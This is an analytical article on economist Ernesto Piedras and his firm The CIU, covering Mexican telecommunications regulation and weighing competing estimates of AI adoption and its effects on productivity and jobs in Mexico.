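# Ernesto Piedras on artificial intelligence, productivity and jobs in Mexico

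## Who Ernesto Piedras is and how Piedras explains the digital economy

Ernesto Piedras is a Mexican economist and the head of The Competitive Intelligence Unit (The CIU), a consultancy in Mexico City that measures telecommunications and technology markets. For more than a decade he has argued publicly about telephone prices, broadcasting rules and the power of one very large company, América Móvil. His firm now also studies how Mexicans use artificial intelligence (AI). Piedras developed his reasoning about the digital economy by studying telephone and internet networks, and that work is the starting point for understanding how he thinks a technology makes a country richer.

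In his earlier work on culture, Piedras published a 2004 book on what the cultural industries add to Mexico's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). In 2008, in *Economía cultural y economía creativa*, a column for the magazine Este País, he urged Mexico to think in terms of "creative industries", a British category that adds design, technology and software to music, film and publishing. In the column, as in his telecommunications work, he starts from what a sector contributes to output, investment, employment and trade, and then asks for clear and stable rules so that the sector can grow.

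By April 2014 Piedras was chief executive of The Competitive Intelligence Unit (The CIU), and he used that title when he presented his view of the sector to a forum on new telecommunications laws in *Legislación Secundaria de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (Piedras, 2014). Ten years later the firm named him as its legal representative in *Formato para participar en la consulta pública*, a submission to the telecommunications regulator. The newspaper Milenio has also called a colleague, Gonzalo Rojon, director of the firm. None of these texts covers where Piedras trained as an economist.

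Piedras writes for the business daily El Economista, and foreign reporters have often asked him to comment on Mexican telephony. The Competitive Intelligence Unit's website collects his remarks to BBC Mundo, The Economist, The New York Times, the Financial Times and El País. Most of them concern competition in a market that América Móvil, the company of the billionaire Carlos Slim, has long led. Piedras told The New York Times that the authorities' attitude had changed and Slim no longer had "a copy of all the keys".

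### What The CIU sells and who might gain

The Competitive Intelligence Unit describes itself as a consulting firm for market strategy, measurement and research, focused on Latin America. Its catalogue lists studies of prepaid and postpaid mobile service, customer turnover, revenue per user, mobile towers, smartphones, tablets, pay television, streaming and apps. Informa Tech's *CIU*, a profile of the firm for a 2020 industry event, says the research helps "institutions and firms" make decisions.

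The firm doesn't name any clients in its description of its business, but two corporate ties are public. The organisers of that 2020 event listed The CIU's profile under sponsors. The event was for mobile virtual operators, companies that sell phone service over networks they rent from others, and Piedras had supported rules that favour such companies in 2014. The CIU also gathered data with DiDi, the ride-hailing company, for an item in Milenio that presented "super apps" as a key to bringing more Mexicans into the financial system. DiDi sells its services through an app, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

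Larger commercial interests may be involved. AT&T, Telefónica and Megacable compete with América Móvil and gain when the state makes América Móvil's network cheaper for them to use. They would probably also be interested in buying studies on towers and customer turnover. This is an inference from the catalogue, and no named contract supports it.

The Competitive Intelligence Unit (CIU) has a more direct interest in public data, because it uses the regulator's quarterly figures in the analyses it sells. In its 2024 submission, the firm complained that the regulator took six to nine months to publish these figures and asked for faster and more detailed ones. The complaint had merit, since the regulator's database showed 82.3 million América Móvil mobile lines for June 2023, while the company had told its investors 83.2 million. Operators' totals are hard to compare because some stopped counting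 a customer after ninety days without a call and others counted the line for up to a year. The CIU also wanted the state-owned operator CFE Telecomunicaciones e Internet para Todos to report the same information as its private competitors.

### Technology, regulation and market

In June 2013, Mexico reformed its constitution to open up telecommunications and broadcasting. Legislators then had to write the secondary laws, the detailed rules for putting the reform into practice. Piedras presented his 2014 slides at a discussion forum on those laws, and the file name of the slides mentions the Senate.

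Piedras described the convergent sector, in which telephone, internet and television companies move into each other's business, as the sum of technology, regulation and the market. He placed investment, infrastructure and innovation under technology. Regulation covers institutions, laws and an overall policy for the sector. The market has a supply side of operators, information technology firms, broadcasters and content producers, and a demand side of individuals, households and firms. Government is on both sides because it provides and buys services.

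The plus signs are used loosely, because the terms have no common unit. The scheme makes more sense as a set of conditions that depend on one another. For example, a good network does little where one seller can keep prices high, and even a good law has little effect if nobody builds networks. Piedras did not say how much of one condition could make up for a lack of another.

In 2014 Piedras focused mostly on regulation, especially one legal reform. Under the old rules, the authorities had to prove that a company was dominant by examining its market share, its power over prices, barriers to entry, the strength of its competitors, access to inputs and various technical criteria. Piedras judged that this approach had produced no results in twenty years. The reform introduced the legal label "preponderant operator" for the dominant company in Mexican telecommunications, which faces stricter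 rules than its rivals. A company receives the label when its national share passes 50%, measured by users, subscribers, audience, traffic or network capacity. América Móvil's share of telecommunications was far above that threshold.

A threshold can be applied quickly, but it ignores how a company became large, so an efficient operator and an abusive one fall under the same rule. Piedras partly answered this objection by presenting the stricter rules as temporary. In his timeline, they would last two to eight years, after which the state would deregulate and only supervise a market that had become competitive. He also marked every measure on his list as consistent with international experience, though he named no country beside any of them.

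### From competition to output

According to the slides, reform produces effective competition, which gives companies a reason to invest and to compete through technology. This investment improves coverage, quality and price, so more households and firms use the services and the economy produces more.

To link competition to investment, Piedras noted that the preponderant operator took 67% of the sector's combined fixed and mobile revenue but made 33% of its investment. He then compared the company's spending per user across several countries from 2009 to 2013, and with that of its Mexican mobile rivals.

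| Who invested, 2009–2013 | US dollars per user | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderant operator in Mexico | 10.3 | 70% |
| Same company in Colombia | 26.0 | 66% |
| Same company in Brazil | 47.7 | 25% |
| Same company, rest of Latin America | 44.5 | not given |
| Mexican rivals, mobile only | 67.8 | 30% |

Spending per user makes small companies look better, because a network is expensive to build even if few people use it. The gap remains after correcting for this. If the market shares are shares of users, the rivals together spent almost three times as much on mobile networks as the preponderant operator did, though they had less than half as many customers.

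The reason for the low Mexican figure is less clear. In Colombia the same company had nearly the same share as in Mexico but invested two and a half times as much per user, so concentration alone cannot explain the difference. Newcomers also have to spend heavily at the start, while an incumbent may already have most of its network in place. In a later article for the trade magazine TVyVideo, Piedras gave investment coefficients of 24.0% for AT&T, 23.3% for Megacable and 11.2% for Telefónica, and concluded that effective competition is the best way to make up Mexico's shortage of infrastructure. But Telefónica was also a challenger, and its coefficient was less than half that of either of the other two, so competing with an incumbent evidently does not guarantee heavy investment.

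In Piedras's account, competition or direct action by the regulator can lower prices. The measures he listed included lower interconnection fees (what one operator pays another to complete a call), an end to national roaming charges, limits on some retail tariffs and a duty to unlock handsets so that customers could change company without buying a new phone. Other measures required the preponderant operator to share its infrastructure and rent out the last stretch of line into homes. Because all of these were to take effect together, a later fall in prices would not show which of them had worked.

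One episode isolates the effect of rivalry on prices fairly well. The Economist, as quoted by The Competitive Intelligence Unit (CIU), reported Piedras's view that AT&T forced Telcel and others to match it when it dropped long-distance charges for calls to the United States. He estimated that this contributed to a further 1.9% fall in prices between May and August 2015. Market shares moved much less. The CIU put América Móvil's share at 60.8% in the third quarter of 2016, only 0.7% below its level in the second quarter of 2013, and complained of "persistent and excessive market concentration". So one challenger with a good offer could lower prices while the structure of the market barely changed, which weakens the idea that concentration must fall before customers benefit.

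Lower prices and wider coverage should narrow the digital divide, the gap between those who have and can use networks, devices and digital skills and those who do not. Piedras compared Mexico's penetration rates in 2013 with the targets for 2018. Mobile broadband stood at 12.3%, against a target of 33.3%; fixed broadband at 14.0%, against 25.8%; and internet users at 43.1%, against 86.9%. Mobile lines stood at 87.8%, against a target of 108.9%, which exceeds 100% because one person can hold several lines. Access is only part of the divide, and none of these four measures captures digital skills or what households and firms do with their connections.

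Piedras bases the last link, from use to national output, on two estimates. He put the loss of social welfare from weak competition at 1.8% of GDP, and the gain in efficiency across the productive economy at 1.26% of GDP. Welfare here means the benefit people get from a service beyond what it costs to provide. When a company with little competition charges well above cost, some customers overpay, and others who would have paid a fair price go without. The efficiency gain comes from businesses, which can produce more cheaply when communication costs less and works better.

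Piedras gave no source or method for either number on the slide. Mexican GDP was then about 1.3 trillion dollars, so the first number, a loss of 1.8% of GDP, comes to about 23 billion dollars a year. Piedras valued the whole telecommunications market at 32.8 billion, so the loss would equal about 70% of the sector's revenue. A loss that large is conceivable if prices were very high and a great many people had no service, but the claim needs a supporting calculation, and the slide has none. The two percentages also measure different things, so they cannot simply be added together.

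The Competitive Intelligence Unit (CIU) still reasons along these lines. It has told Milenio that uncertainty over a telecommunications law was leading some operators to review their investment plans, which is the 2014 argument in reverse. In September 2026 the firm's press page, *Comunicados de prensa*, highlighted a proposed 12% cut in what operators pay for several bands of radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry mobile signals. The firm also argued there that the number of customers who keep their phone number when they switch company had become a poorer guide to competition. These texts are unsigned, so they are evidence of the firm's thinking and only indirectly of Piedras's.

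### Mexico's economy and the step to AI

Connections in Mexico are cheap, but labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked, has long been low. Most employment is also informal, without the legal and social protection of a formal job. Samaniego (2026), in *El empleo en México*, counted both among the country's most persistent weaknesses and put the informality rate at about 51%, against a Latin American average of about 47%. Most Mexican businesses are also very small, and a shop with two workers has fewer tasks to reorganise around a new technology than a bank does.

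It remains unclear in which text Piedras first applied his reasoning to AI, and whether he sees AI as one more digital technology or something different. His firm, CIU, has approached the subject through market research, including a study, reported by Milenio, of which generation knows and uses AI most. In that study, the firm treats AI much as it treats smartphones or streaming, as something whose users it can count and group. The natural measure for such work is the AI adoption rate, the share of a stated group (people, workers or firms) that uses AI in a stated period.

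The telecommunications argument applies only partly to AI, because it begins with networks that companies must build in Mexico. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, reaches its users over existing networks, and the companies that develop the leading models are mostly foreign. Stricter rules for América Móvil may help more Mexicans connect, but they give these AI developers little reason to invest more or charge less.

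Employment is the other difficulty, because AI can automate tasks that workers did before, which a better telephone line seldom does. Wider use of AI might therefore raise output and reduce demand for some kinds of labour at the same time. In 2008 Piedras listed employment among the things to measure about a cultural sector. His 2014 slides on telecommunications include figures for lines, users, investment and GDP, but none for jobs.

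## How many people and firms in Mexico use AI, according to The CIU and others

Google has reported that 66% of Mexicans use AI, and Microsoft has put the figure at 17.8%, both for late 2025. Surveys of companies give other results. The estimates differ because each measures something different: people who have tried a chatbot, people who use one at work, firms, hours or telephones.

The CIU opens a release on AI by calling it one of the most influential technological applications of the twenty-first century, and writes that it is transforming industries, services and daily life. That may well be right, but it doesn't measure adoption. An adoption rate needs a defined group, period and question. The question matters most, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT seldom or never open it, and the firm's generational study, which Milenio reported, covered both knowing about AI and using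 it. Without a published sample and questionnaire, a reader cannot check whether the interviewers reached people who are offline, or whether trying AI once counted as use.

### Phones as a measure of access

The CIU publishes much more detail about smartphones. It estimates that Mexicans buy about 32 million new ones a year for about 142 billion pesos, or roughly 4,440 pesos each.

A telecommunications consultancy has good reasons to count devices. Mobile operators sell handsets as well as service, and Piedras projected in *Smartphones en México* (El Economista, 2026) that handset sales would bring them 106.3 billion pesos in 2026. Most Mexicans also go online by phone, so the quality of their phones limits which services operators can sell them. Manufacturers are another likely audience, since The CIU describes Mexico as one of Latin America's most attractive markets for them.

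Other figures in the same column, which Piedras published on November 25, provide a check on the 32 million. He counted 153.1 million mobile lines in the third quarter of 2026, 96.0% of them belonging to smartphone users, and wrote that people replace their phones every 26.3 months on average. If each of those 147 million smartphone lines had its own phone, Mexicans would acquire about 67 million phones a year, more than twice The CIU's number. Some people have two lines on one phone, which explains part of the gap. Second-hand phones probably explain much of the rest. About 70% of mobile phones in Mexico go on to a second period of use, according to a study by the Ellen MacArthur Foundation and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation cited in El Economista's *Los envíos de smartphones en México cayeron 26% en el tercer trimestre* (2026).

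The price estimates are easier to reconcile. Piedras put average spending on phones at 3,544 pesos in late 2018 and 5,017 pesos in the third quarter of 2026, so The CIU's undated estimate of 4,440 pesos probably comes from a year in between. From 2018 to 2026, average spending rose 41.6% in nominal pesos, or about 4.6% a year. That is close to general inflation over the period, so Mexicans may be spending little more on phones in real terms than in 2018.

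The estimate of 32 million may also be too high for 2026. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, found that smartphone shipments to Mexico fell 26% in the third quarter from a year earlier. Shipments are deliveries to distributors and shops, so purchases by customers may have fallen less. AI is part of the cause, because chip makers have prioritized memory for AI servers, which earns them more, and cut production of phone memory. Counterpoint expected the worst shortages and price rises in the chips for cheap models, and phones under 250 dollars made up 64% of Mexican sales in 2025. The average phone already costs 52.4% of a monthly minimum wage, so the AI boom could make it harder for poor households to buy the phones they would use to access AI.

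None of these numbers measures AI use. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs in a data centre, so even a cheap smartphone can open it. Nearly every smartphone owner with a data connection therefore has access, whether or not they use it.

Expensive phones can run some AI functions on the device, and Mexicans have been switching to more expensive models. Piedras reported that low-end models fell from 45.0% of smartphones in 2018 to 12.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while high-end models grew from 6.0% to 18.3%. He attributed the shift to demand for memory, processing power, cameras and batteries, and did not mention AI.

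Another market research firm, Circana, has counted phones with built-in AI. Fuentes (2026), in *Los celulares con IA concentran el 46% del valor del mercado mexicano*, reported that their share of sales rose from 39% to 46% between June 2025 and July 2026. The headline presents this as a share of money spent, but the article's opening line presents it as a share of phones sold. A share of money spent seems more likely. The CIU defines high-end phones as those costing over 10,000 pesos. If these made up 18.3% of phones sold, they would account for 46% of spending at an average price of about 12,600 pesos each. A 46% share of phones sold would mean that AI functions had already spread well into the middle of the market, whereas Circana places the growth in the high and premium segments. Circana's Israel Krauss also said that many buyers get AI functions without looking for them. Even an exact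 count of AI phones would therefore overstate how many people wanted AI, and it would leave out everyone who uses a chatbot on an older phone.

### Why 66% and 17.8% can both be right

The polling company Ipsos ran Google's survey in 21 countries, and Valverde (2026) reported the results for Mexico in *General AI Adoption in Mexico Reaches 66%*. The newspaper El Cronista covered Microsoft's estimate. A third estimate, by the research centre Centro-i para la Sociedad del Futuro, is about working time and appeared in El Economista's *La IA generativa se usa en 12 de cada 1,000 horas trabajadas* (2026).

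| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Google | People who use AI for any purpose | Late 2025 | 66% |
| Microsoft | Economically active people who use AI in their work, according to El Cronista | Second half of 2025 | 17.8% |
| Centro-i | Hours of work done with the help of generative AI | First half of 2026 | 1.2% |

Google's figure of 66% is 3.7 times Microsoft's 17.8%, but both could be correct. About 81 in every 100 Mexicans use the internet, based on the 80.8% in the *20° Estudio sobre los hábitos de usuarios de Internet en México 2024* (2024). Ipsos usually runs its multi-country surveys online. If it did so here, the 66% would apply only to internet users, or about 53 in every 100 Mexicans. Microsoft's figure would then follow if one in three of those 53 used AI for work.

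One in three is plausible. Google's survey found that 85% of adult students, who may not have jobs, use AI in their studies. Recreational use was also common, at 78%. The calculation is rough because the population includes children and retired people, most of whom are not in the workforce, and because the internet figure is older than the other two.

El Cronista's description of the Microsoft measure may be too narrow, however. Microsoft has generally defined it as the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during the period, for any purpose, and has estimated it from usage data on its own systems, with corrections for other devices. Under that definition, the gap must come from the method rather than from the difference between work and leisure use. Someone who tried a chatbot once can truthfully tell an interviewer that they use AI, but may not appear in six months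 of usage data. Microsoft also has better data on computers than on phones, so its estimate for Mexico, where so many people go online by phone, depends heavily on the correction. An error in that correction could make the Mexican figure too low.

The two companies also report very different rates of growth. Google's figure rose by 30 percentage points in two years, from about 36%. Microsoft's rose by 1.1 points in half a year, from 16.7%, a pace that would add between four and five points in two years. The share of people who have ever tried AI can rise quickly when a product becomes famous, while regular use may spread more slowly.

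Google and Microsoft both sell AI products and benefit if customers believe everyone else is adopting them. Google's executive for Spanish-speaking Latin America, Adriana Noreña, used the survey to argue that AI had become a real engine of learning and efficiency. A low figure can also help sell AI. Microsoft's Manuel Pliego told reporters that countries that adopt more AI can also expect more growth, which makes Mexico's middling position a reason to buy. These interests are not evidence that either number is wrong, but they make the missing details about definitions more important.

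A newspaper poll offers some evidence that AI is widely familiar. *Actitudes hacia la inteligencia artificial* (Moreno, 2026) reported that 69% of respondents in El Financiero's national survey of August 2026 had a good opinion of AI, and that ChatGPT was the tool they used most. The 69% does not confirm Google's 66%, because people can like a technology they rarely use.

### How much of the working day

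Centro-i measures time spent on AI because a count of users treats a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as one who uses it all day. It took estimates of how long people in Mexico spend on generative AI from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app and website traffic, and assumed that 30% of that time was for work. It then compared the result with total hours worked from the national employment survey. Generative AI use at work equalled four of every 1,000 hours worked in 2024, nine in 2025 and twelve in the first half of 2026.

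The result is proportional to the assumed 30% share of work. If the true share were 15%, the 2026 figure would be six hours in 1,000, and if it were 60%, it would be 24. The trend is more reliable than the level, because the figure would still have tripled since 2024 if the assumption were off by the same proportion every year. But if people had shifted from playing with chatbots to working with them, Centro-i would have understated the growth.

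The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that workers in the United States used AI for 5.97% of working hours in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.27% in the second, about five times the Mexican estimate. Its survey asks workers aged 18 to 64 how long they used AI in the previous week, which they may misremember. The Mexican estimate relies on traffic data, which can miss AI built into office software. The assumption that 30% of recorded use was for work cannot explain the whole difference, because Mexico would reach only 4% even if every minute Sensor Tower recorded had been work.

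Nine hours in 1,000 is about 22 minutes of a forty-hour week, averaged over all workers. If 17.8% of workers used AI, each user would spend about two hours a week on it. If 66% did, each would spend about half an hour, so even the higher headcount is compatible with very light use at work. Both amounts are possible, so the time data can't be used to tell which headcount is closer to the truth.

### Firms

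Company surveys produce high numbers partly because a firm counts as an AI user if even one employee uses it. A 200-person business where one accountant drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

The consultancy Strand Partners found that 48% of Mexican firms used AI in 2026, up from 38% a year earlier, according to El Financiero's *Adoptar IA fue sencillo, lo que sigue es el verdadero desafío* (2026). Strand Partners did the research with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out the computing power many firms use to run AI and so profits if managers conclude they are falling behind.

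The article also puts the number of organisations that use AI at more than 2.5 million. Dividing that by 48% gives a total of about 5.2 million, so the estimate appears to cover nearly every business in the country, including family shops and food stalls. Medium and large companies are a very small part of that total, so most of the 2.5 million would have to be tiny businesses. A survey that mainly reached offices with managers could not support that estimate.

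Estimates of AI adoption can be checked against internet use, which INEGI, the national statistics office, asks about in its economic census. A business without a connection can hardly use AI except through someone's personal phone, but that exception is a large one in Mexico. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot on a phone how to word a sign might reasonably tell Strand Partners that the business uses AI, while INEGI records a shop without internet. The national adoption rate can change a great deal depending on whether such use counts as a firm adopting AI.

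*IA en el mundo corporativo* (2025), a survey published by the business software company SAP, found that larger firms were more likely to expect AI to have a great impact on their industry. The share was 63% among the smallest firms, 65% among small, 81% among medium and 84% among large ones, and 72% overall. Given that overall figure, the smallest firms made up at most 57% of the sample, well below their share of Mexican businesses, so SAP's totals lean towards larger companies.

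SAP also reported that 43% of firms were already seeing results from AI, 49% expected them within six to twelve months, and 8% expected them in two to four years. These answers add up to 100%, so they leave out firms that have no AI or expect nothing from it. The 43% therefore describes how far along companies with AI plans believed they were. It is not an adoption rate and is not comparable with the 48% from Strand Partners.

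Fuentes (2026) reported in *Las empresas en México deben tomar una decisión* that Mexican companies with a specific AI budget devote 12% of their technology spending to AI and expect to devote 21% in three years. The figures exclude companies without such a budget. If companies with an AI budget accounted for a quarter of all business technology spending in Mexico, their AI budgets would make up 3% of the total.

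## What Piedras expects AI to do to productivity and jobs, and what policies Piedras recommends

No signed text has been found in which Piedras forecasts how AI will affect productivity or jobs. His signed articles make a general case for digital networks, and his firm has published a few unsigned lines about AI, so any account of what he expects from AI is partly inference.

Piedras made his plainest forecast about digital technology in general in a TVyVideo article on fixed networks. He wrote that universal adoption of information and communication technologies would have "repeated direct and indirect effects" on Mexico's productive sector and so on the welfare of all Mexicans. A direct effect might be a workshop taking orders online, and an indirect one might be the extra business for its suppliers.

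The CIU described AI as an emerging key factor in the transformation of the telecommunications industry, which is a forecast. It also said that AI is already transforming industries and services. The texts were online by April 2025 but have no dates, so it isn't possible to tell whether the firm moved from one position to the other.

### Productivity

AI raises labour productivity when a worker finishes a task faster or better and the employer uses the gain. An accountant who drafts letters in half the time adds nothing to output if there is no other work to do.

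Generative AI assisted about 12 of every 1,000 hours worked in Mexico in early 2026. If workers got twice as much done in those hours, and the hours were of average value, national output would be 1.2% higher than without it. The hours are probably worth more than average, because office staff use chatbots more than farm workers do. If they were worth three times the average, the gain would be 3.6%. But doubling is a generous assumption. If workers got 25% more done, the gain would be between 0.3% and 0.9%. These estimates exclude older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand or inspects parts on a production line.

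Some evidence on those older kinds of AI comes from Colombia. Duran-Vanegas's *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy* compared manufacturers that used AI, according to a 2019 survey, with those that did not. It used entropy balancing, which here gave more weight to non-users whose characteristics and earlier productivity resembled those of the users. Labour productivity rose 16% more among the AI users from 2016 to 2019, or about 5% a year. But weighting cannot remove every difference between the two groups. For example, a better manager hired in 2017 might have both bought AI and raised productivity in other ways.

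The closest Mexican study comes from the University of Colima. Reyes Soto, Vázquez Pérez and Polanco Gaytán (2026), in *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en los niveles educativos*, published in the journal Portes, followed 79 branches of manufacturing from 2019 to 2022. Their equation relates value added per hour worked to several features of each branch:

productivity = constant + b₁ × workers + b₂ × technology + b₃ × pay + schooling terms + error

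They estimated it once with workforce and schooling figures for men (306 observations) and once with those for women (301).

| Effect on productivity of | Men's version | Women's version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology use | −0.002 | 0.012 |
| Pay | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Workers with no schooling | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Workers with basic schooling | 0.020 | −0.019 |
| Workers with upper secondary schooling | 0.041 | 0.014 |
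| Workers with higher education | 0.026 | −0.004 |

The article's title refers to AI, but its technology variable measures technology in general, as a stand-in, because specific data on AI in Mexican industry are hard to get. The study period ended about a month after the release of ChatGPT, so the results contain almost no information about generative AI.

Both versions use the same figures for each branch's productivity and technology use, so the opposite signs for technology reflect how sensitive the estimate is to the other variables in the equation, not a difference between men and women. In the paper's preliminary estimates, the technology coefficient was positive in both versions, between 0.008 and 0.010.

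A more serious problem is the authors' choice of "instruments". Their method, the generalised method of moments, uses these variables to try to separate cause from effect. Instruments must be related to the factors under study but unrelated to the unexplained part of productivity. The authors included productivity itself among them, which cannot be unrelated to its own unexplained part. The instruments failed the authors' own check in both versions, with a probability that rounds to zero.

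Reyes Soto and colleagues also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one variable help predict another. Past technology use did not help predict productivity (p = 0.47), although they wrote that it did. Past productivity helped predict pay (p = 0.001), but not the reverse (p = 0.36). Each branch contributed only two usable years to these tests, so they are weak evidence either way. The results are consistent with pay rising after a branch becomes more productive, which would support Piedras's argument, but they don't identify technology as the cause.

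The equation cannot support the article's conclusion that AI polarised wages, because it treats pay as a cause of productivity and never as a result of technology. The data also cover only manufacturing. Banks, call centres and shops probably have more tasks suited to generative AI than a tannery, and informal work, about half of Mexican employment, hardly appears in a survey of industrial companies.

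### Employment

A firm that automates a task needs fewer hours of labour for it. It may then cut jobs, or it may lower its prices, sell more and hire people for other tasks. Piedras's account of telecommunications relies on lower prices and more customers. The same logic applied to AI would favour the second, more hopeful outcome, but his account does not cover automation.

The Colima figures show little sign that machines replaced manufacturing workers before 2023. Employment in communications equipment grew 7.3% a year from 2019 to 2022, while technology use grew 6.6%. In leather goods, employment fell 6.5% a year and technology use fell 6.6%, while in clothing, employment fell 2.7% a year and technology use fell 6.5%. If machines had replaced workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen where technology use was rising. Reyes Soto and colleagues suggested technology as a possible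 cause of the job losses in leather and clothing, but their other explanation, competition from cheaper imports, fits the numbers better.

The article gives growth in technology use as 9.84% for computers and 6.63% for communications equipment, and it gives the same two numbers for growth in women's employment in those branches. This is probably a copying error, and it would make technology and jobs seem to rise together.

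More recently, PwC's *Barómetro de la IA en el mundo laboral 2026* (2026) used job adverts to find that demand for AI talent in Mexico doubled in 2025, with about 35,000 new vacancies. The wider study covered more than a billion adverts across six continents, and PwC took the Mexican figure as a sign that the market was at an early stage. The 35,000 vacancies equal about six for every 10,000 of Mexico's roughly 60 million workers.

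Job adverts show only what employers ask for. An employer may add AI to the description of an existing job or never fill the post, and adverts don't record when a company stops hiring junior clerks because of AI. Informal employers seldom post formal adverts. The PwC figure is therefore good evidence that demand is growing for a small group of specialists, but it doesn't show the net effect on jobs.

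Any later weakness in the job market will be hard to attribute to AI, because Mexico had a similar problem long before. A Bank of Mexico economist writing for IZA World of Labor, an online series of research summaries, reviewed 2005 to 2025 and found that the informal share of employment had stagnated and that the country struggled to create well-paid jobs. The unemployment rate would also be a poor warning sign, because Mexico has no general unemployment insurance. A clerk who loses a formal job to software may start selling food or driving for an app within weeks, and would then appear as employed in the official figures despite earning less and having no social security.

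### Competitiveness

A country can gain from AI by using it to produce more cheaply than its rivals, or by selling the equipment that AI needs. Mexico has done better at selling equipment. Mexico Now's *Mexico, economy & AI*, drawing on an analysis by the bank BBVA's research arm, reported that exports of computers and electronics grew strongly while AI adoption at home lagged. Such exports can grow even when few Mexican firms use AI, because factories can assemble servers for data centres abroad, such as those in Texas.

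Export growth of this kind depends heavily on access to the United States market. In unsigned texts, the CIU warned that tariffs threatened the essence of globalisation and called for an analysis of the risks to Mexican telecommunications. A tariff could easily affect electronics exporters more than anything Mexico does about AI adoption.

A study by the business school IPADE, Empresas Globales and Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI advice, ranked Mexico 45th in the world for AI readiness. IPADE's *Mexico ranks 45th globally in AI readiness* describes a historic opportunity for productivity and competitiveness, which is a forecast. The evidence behind it includes interviews with chief executives and board members and a survey of senior executives at 44 companies, which together represent about 3.3% of GDP. Companies of that size can afford consultants and data teams, so their answers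 reveal little about the small businesses where most Mexicans work.

Piedras argued that telecommunications should be at the centre of Mexico's strategy for competitiveness and for economic and social development on the "new geopolitical chessboard". Good networks help a company that runs AI in a distant data centre, but the firms in BBVA Research's account already had enough connectivity to export sophisticated electronics. Something other than the network must therefore explain why AI use in Mexico lagged.

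### Competition rules

Piedras's most developed remedy is strict regulation of América Móvil. In 2014 he expected the special rules for the company to last two to eight years. Eight years after the 2013 reform, he wrote that the conditions for lifting the rules still did not exist and that the rules needed strengthening. He has also argued that deregulating the company would violate the constitutional right to connectivity.

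In another article, however, Piedras wrote that measures to speed up competition should not be permanent, and cited the United Kingdom and the United States, which moved to ordinary supervision after 10 to 12 years. The Mexican regulator declared América Móvil preponderant in March 2014, so Mexico reached 12 years in March 2026.

A critic could fairly ask why more special rules should work when market share has changed so little after so many years of them. Piedras answers that the authorities applied the rules late and incompletely, and he has asked for compliance, effective execution and an end to delays. His answer is reasonable but hard to test, since a supporter of the rules can blame weak enforcement for any disappointing result. Comparing the rules that the regulator fully enforced with those it did not would help to settle the question.

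The articles are about telephone, internet and television services, so applying them to AI is only an inference. The legal test of preponderance covers only telecommunications and broadcasting, so an AI company could serve nine in ten Mexican users without being classed as preponderant.

### Access, prices and skills

The other recurring theme in Piedras's work is universal access, which depends on what people can afford. According to The CIU, 83% of Mexico's mobile lines are prepaid, so customers buy credit for a limited time and lose their mobile connection when it runs out. These limits matter less for AI than for entertainment, since a written exchange with a chatbot uses far less data than a video.

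Phones are the larger expense, at about 5,000 pesos on average, so a universal access policy that covers only the network would leave out people who cannot afford to replace a broken phone.

The main objection to this remedy is that access alone may not raise output. Most Mexican workers already carry a smartphone, yet productivity is still low. The former telecommunications regulator, the IFT, cited a study by Concanaco, a confederation of chambers of commerce, in which only 15% of micro, small and medium-sized businesses had an efficient digital strategy. The IFT asked whether AI could speed up their digital transformation. A chatbot might help a shop write adverts or organise its accounts, but AI can't forecast sales if the owner keeps no sales records.

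BBVA, quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico has ‘enormous opportunities’ but a productivity crisis*, said that 13.8% of Mexican workers have higher education and that this low share limits productivity and perpetuates informality. The bank recommends combining public and private investment, modern infrastructure, better education and a strategy that includes AI.

Piedras partly answers this objection by asking for universal adoption as well as coverage, since adoption requires people to know what to do with a connection. But in his known statements, he has not answered it for AI or proposed a programme of AI training or support for small firms.

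Training alone would not be enough either. According to the review in IZA World of Labor, Mexico had trouble creating well-paid jobs despite a better-educated workforce, a stable economy and openness to trade. More education evidently does not guarantee employers who can use it. At the meeting covered by Mexico News Daily, an economist named Levy said that informal businesses had multiplied over two decades and called for gradual reform of labour, tax and social protection policies. If a family workshop stays small because growing would raise its taxes and social security charges, cheaper internet and a course in AI would not remove that reason.

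This objection is the hardest for Piedras to answer, because his remedies make digital services cheaper without changing what a business gains from growing or becoming formal. His best defence would be that better networks help even small informal businesses find customers. That is probably true, but helping a food stall find customers raises national productivity much less than turning stalls into companies.

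### What Mexico has taken up by late 2026

The institutions that oversee competition have changed in a direction that Piedras's firm dislikes. Congress passed a new telecommunications law in July 2025, and the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT) replaced the IFT. Convergencialatina's *Three months into the CRT* (2026) reported that the commission began work in mid-October 2025 amid distrust from regulated companies, opposition politicians and the United States. Piedras's colleague Gonzalo Rojon wrote that the law "forces us to defend the basics again". Rojon signed that criticism alone, so it does not show what Piedras himself thinks of the law.

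The commission's early plans included radio bands for private networks, which a factory or mine can use to connect its own machines. Convergencialatina did not present this as AI policy, but private networks could help industrial AI more directly than wider household coverage would, because software that predicts breakdowns needs constant data from the machines.

The government has moved closer to The CIU's position on spectrum prices. According to Milenio, the firm argued that these prices should be a priority in the review of the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada. It also listed Telcel's market concentration and the end of the IFT as points for the talks. The federal fees bill for 2027 then proposed the 12% cut for several mobile bands. The CIU called the bill the first significant adjustment to these charges in Mexico's history.

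A lower fee reduces operators' costs, but they can keep the saving as profit if customers can't switch to another operator. Piedras's reasoning implies that operators would pass the saving on only to the extent that they compete. Cheaper mobile plans also wouldn't directly make firms more productive.

UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), which assessed Mexico's readiness for AI, made recommendations for a national strategy. Such a strategy could assign responsibility for training, data and support to small businesses, none of which a telecommunications regulator controls. Putting telecommunications at the centre of development policy, as Piedras wants, would not meet the need for these and might compete with them for public money.

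In December 2025, a Green Party senator presented the Senate with an AI bill, the *Ley General Para El Uso Y Control De La Inteligencia Artificial* (Senado de la República, 2025), which would apply to both the public and private sectors. A law on the use and control of AI can protect people from harmful systems without giving small firms the skills or capital to adopt useful ones.

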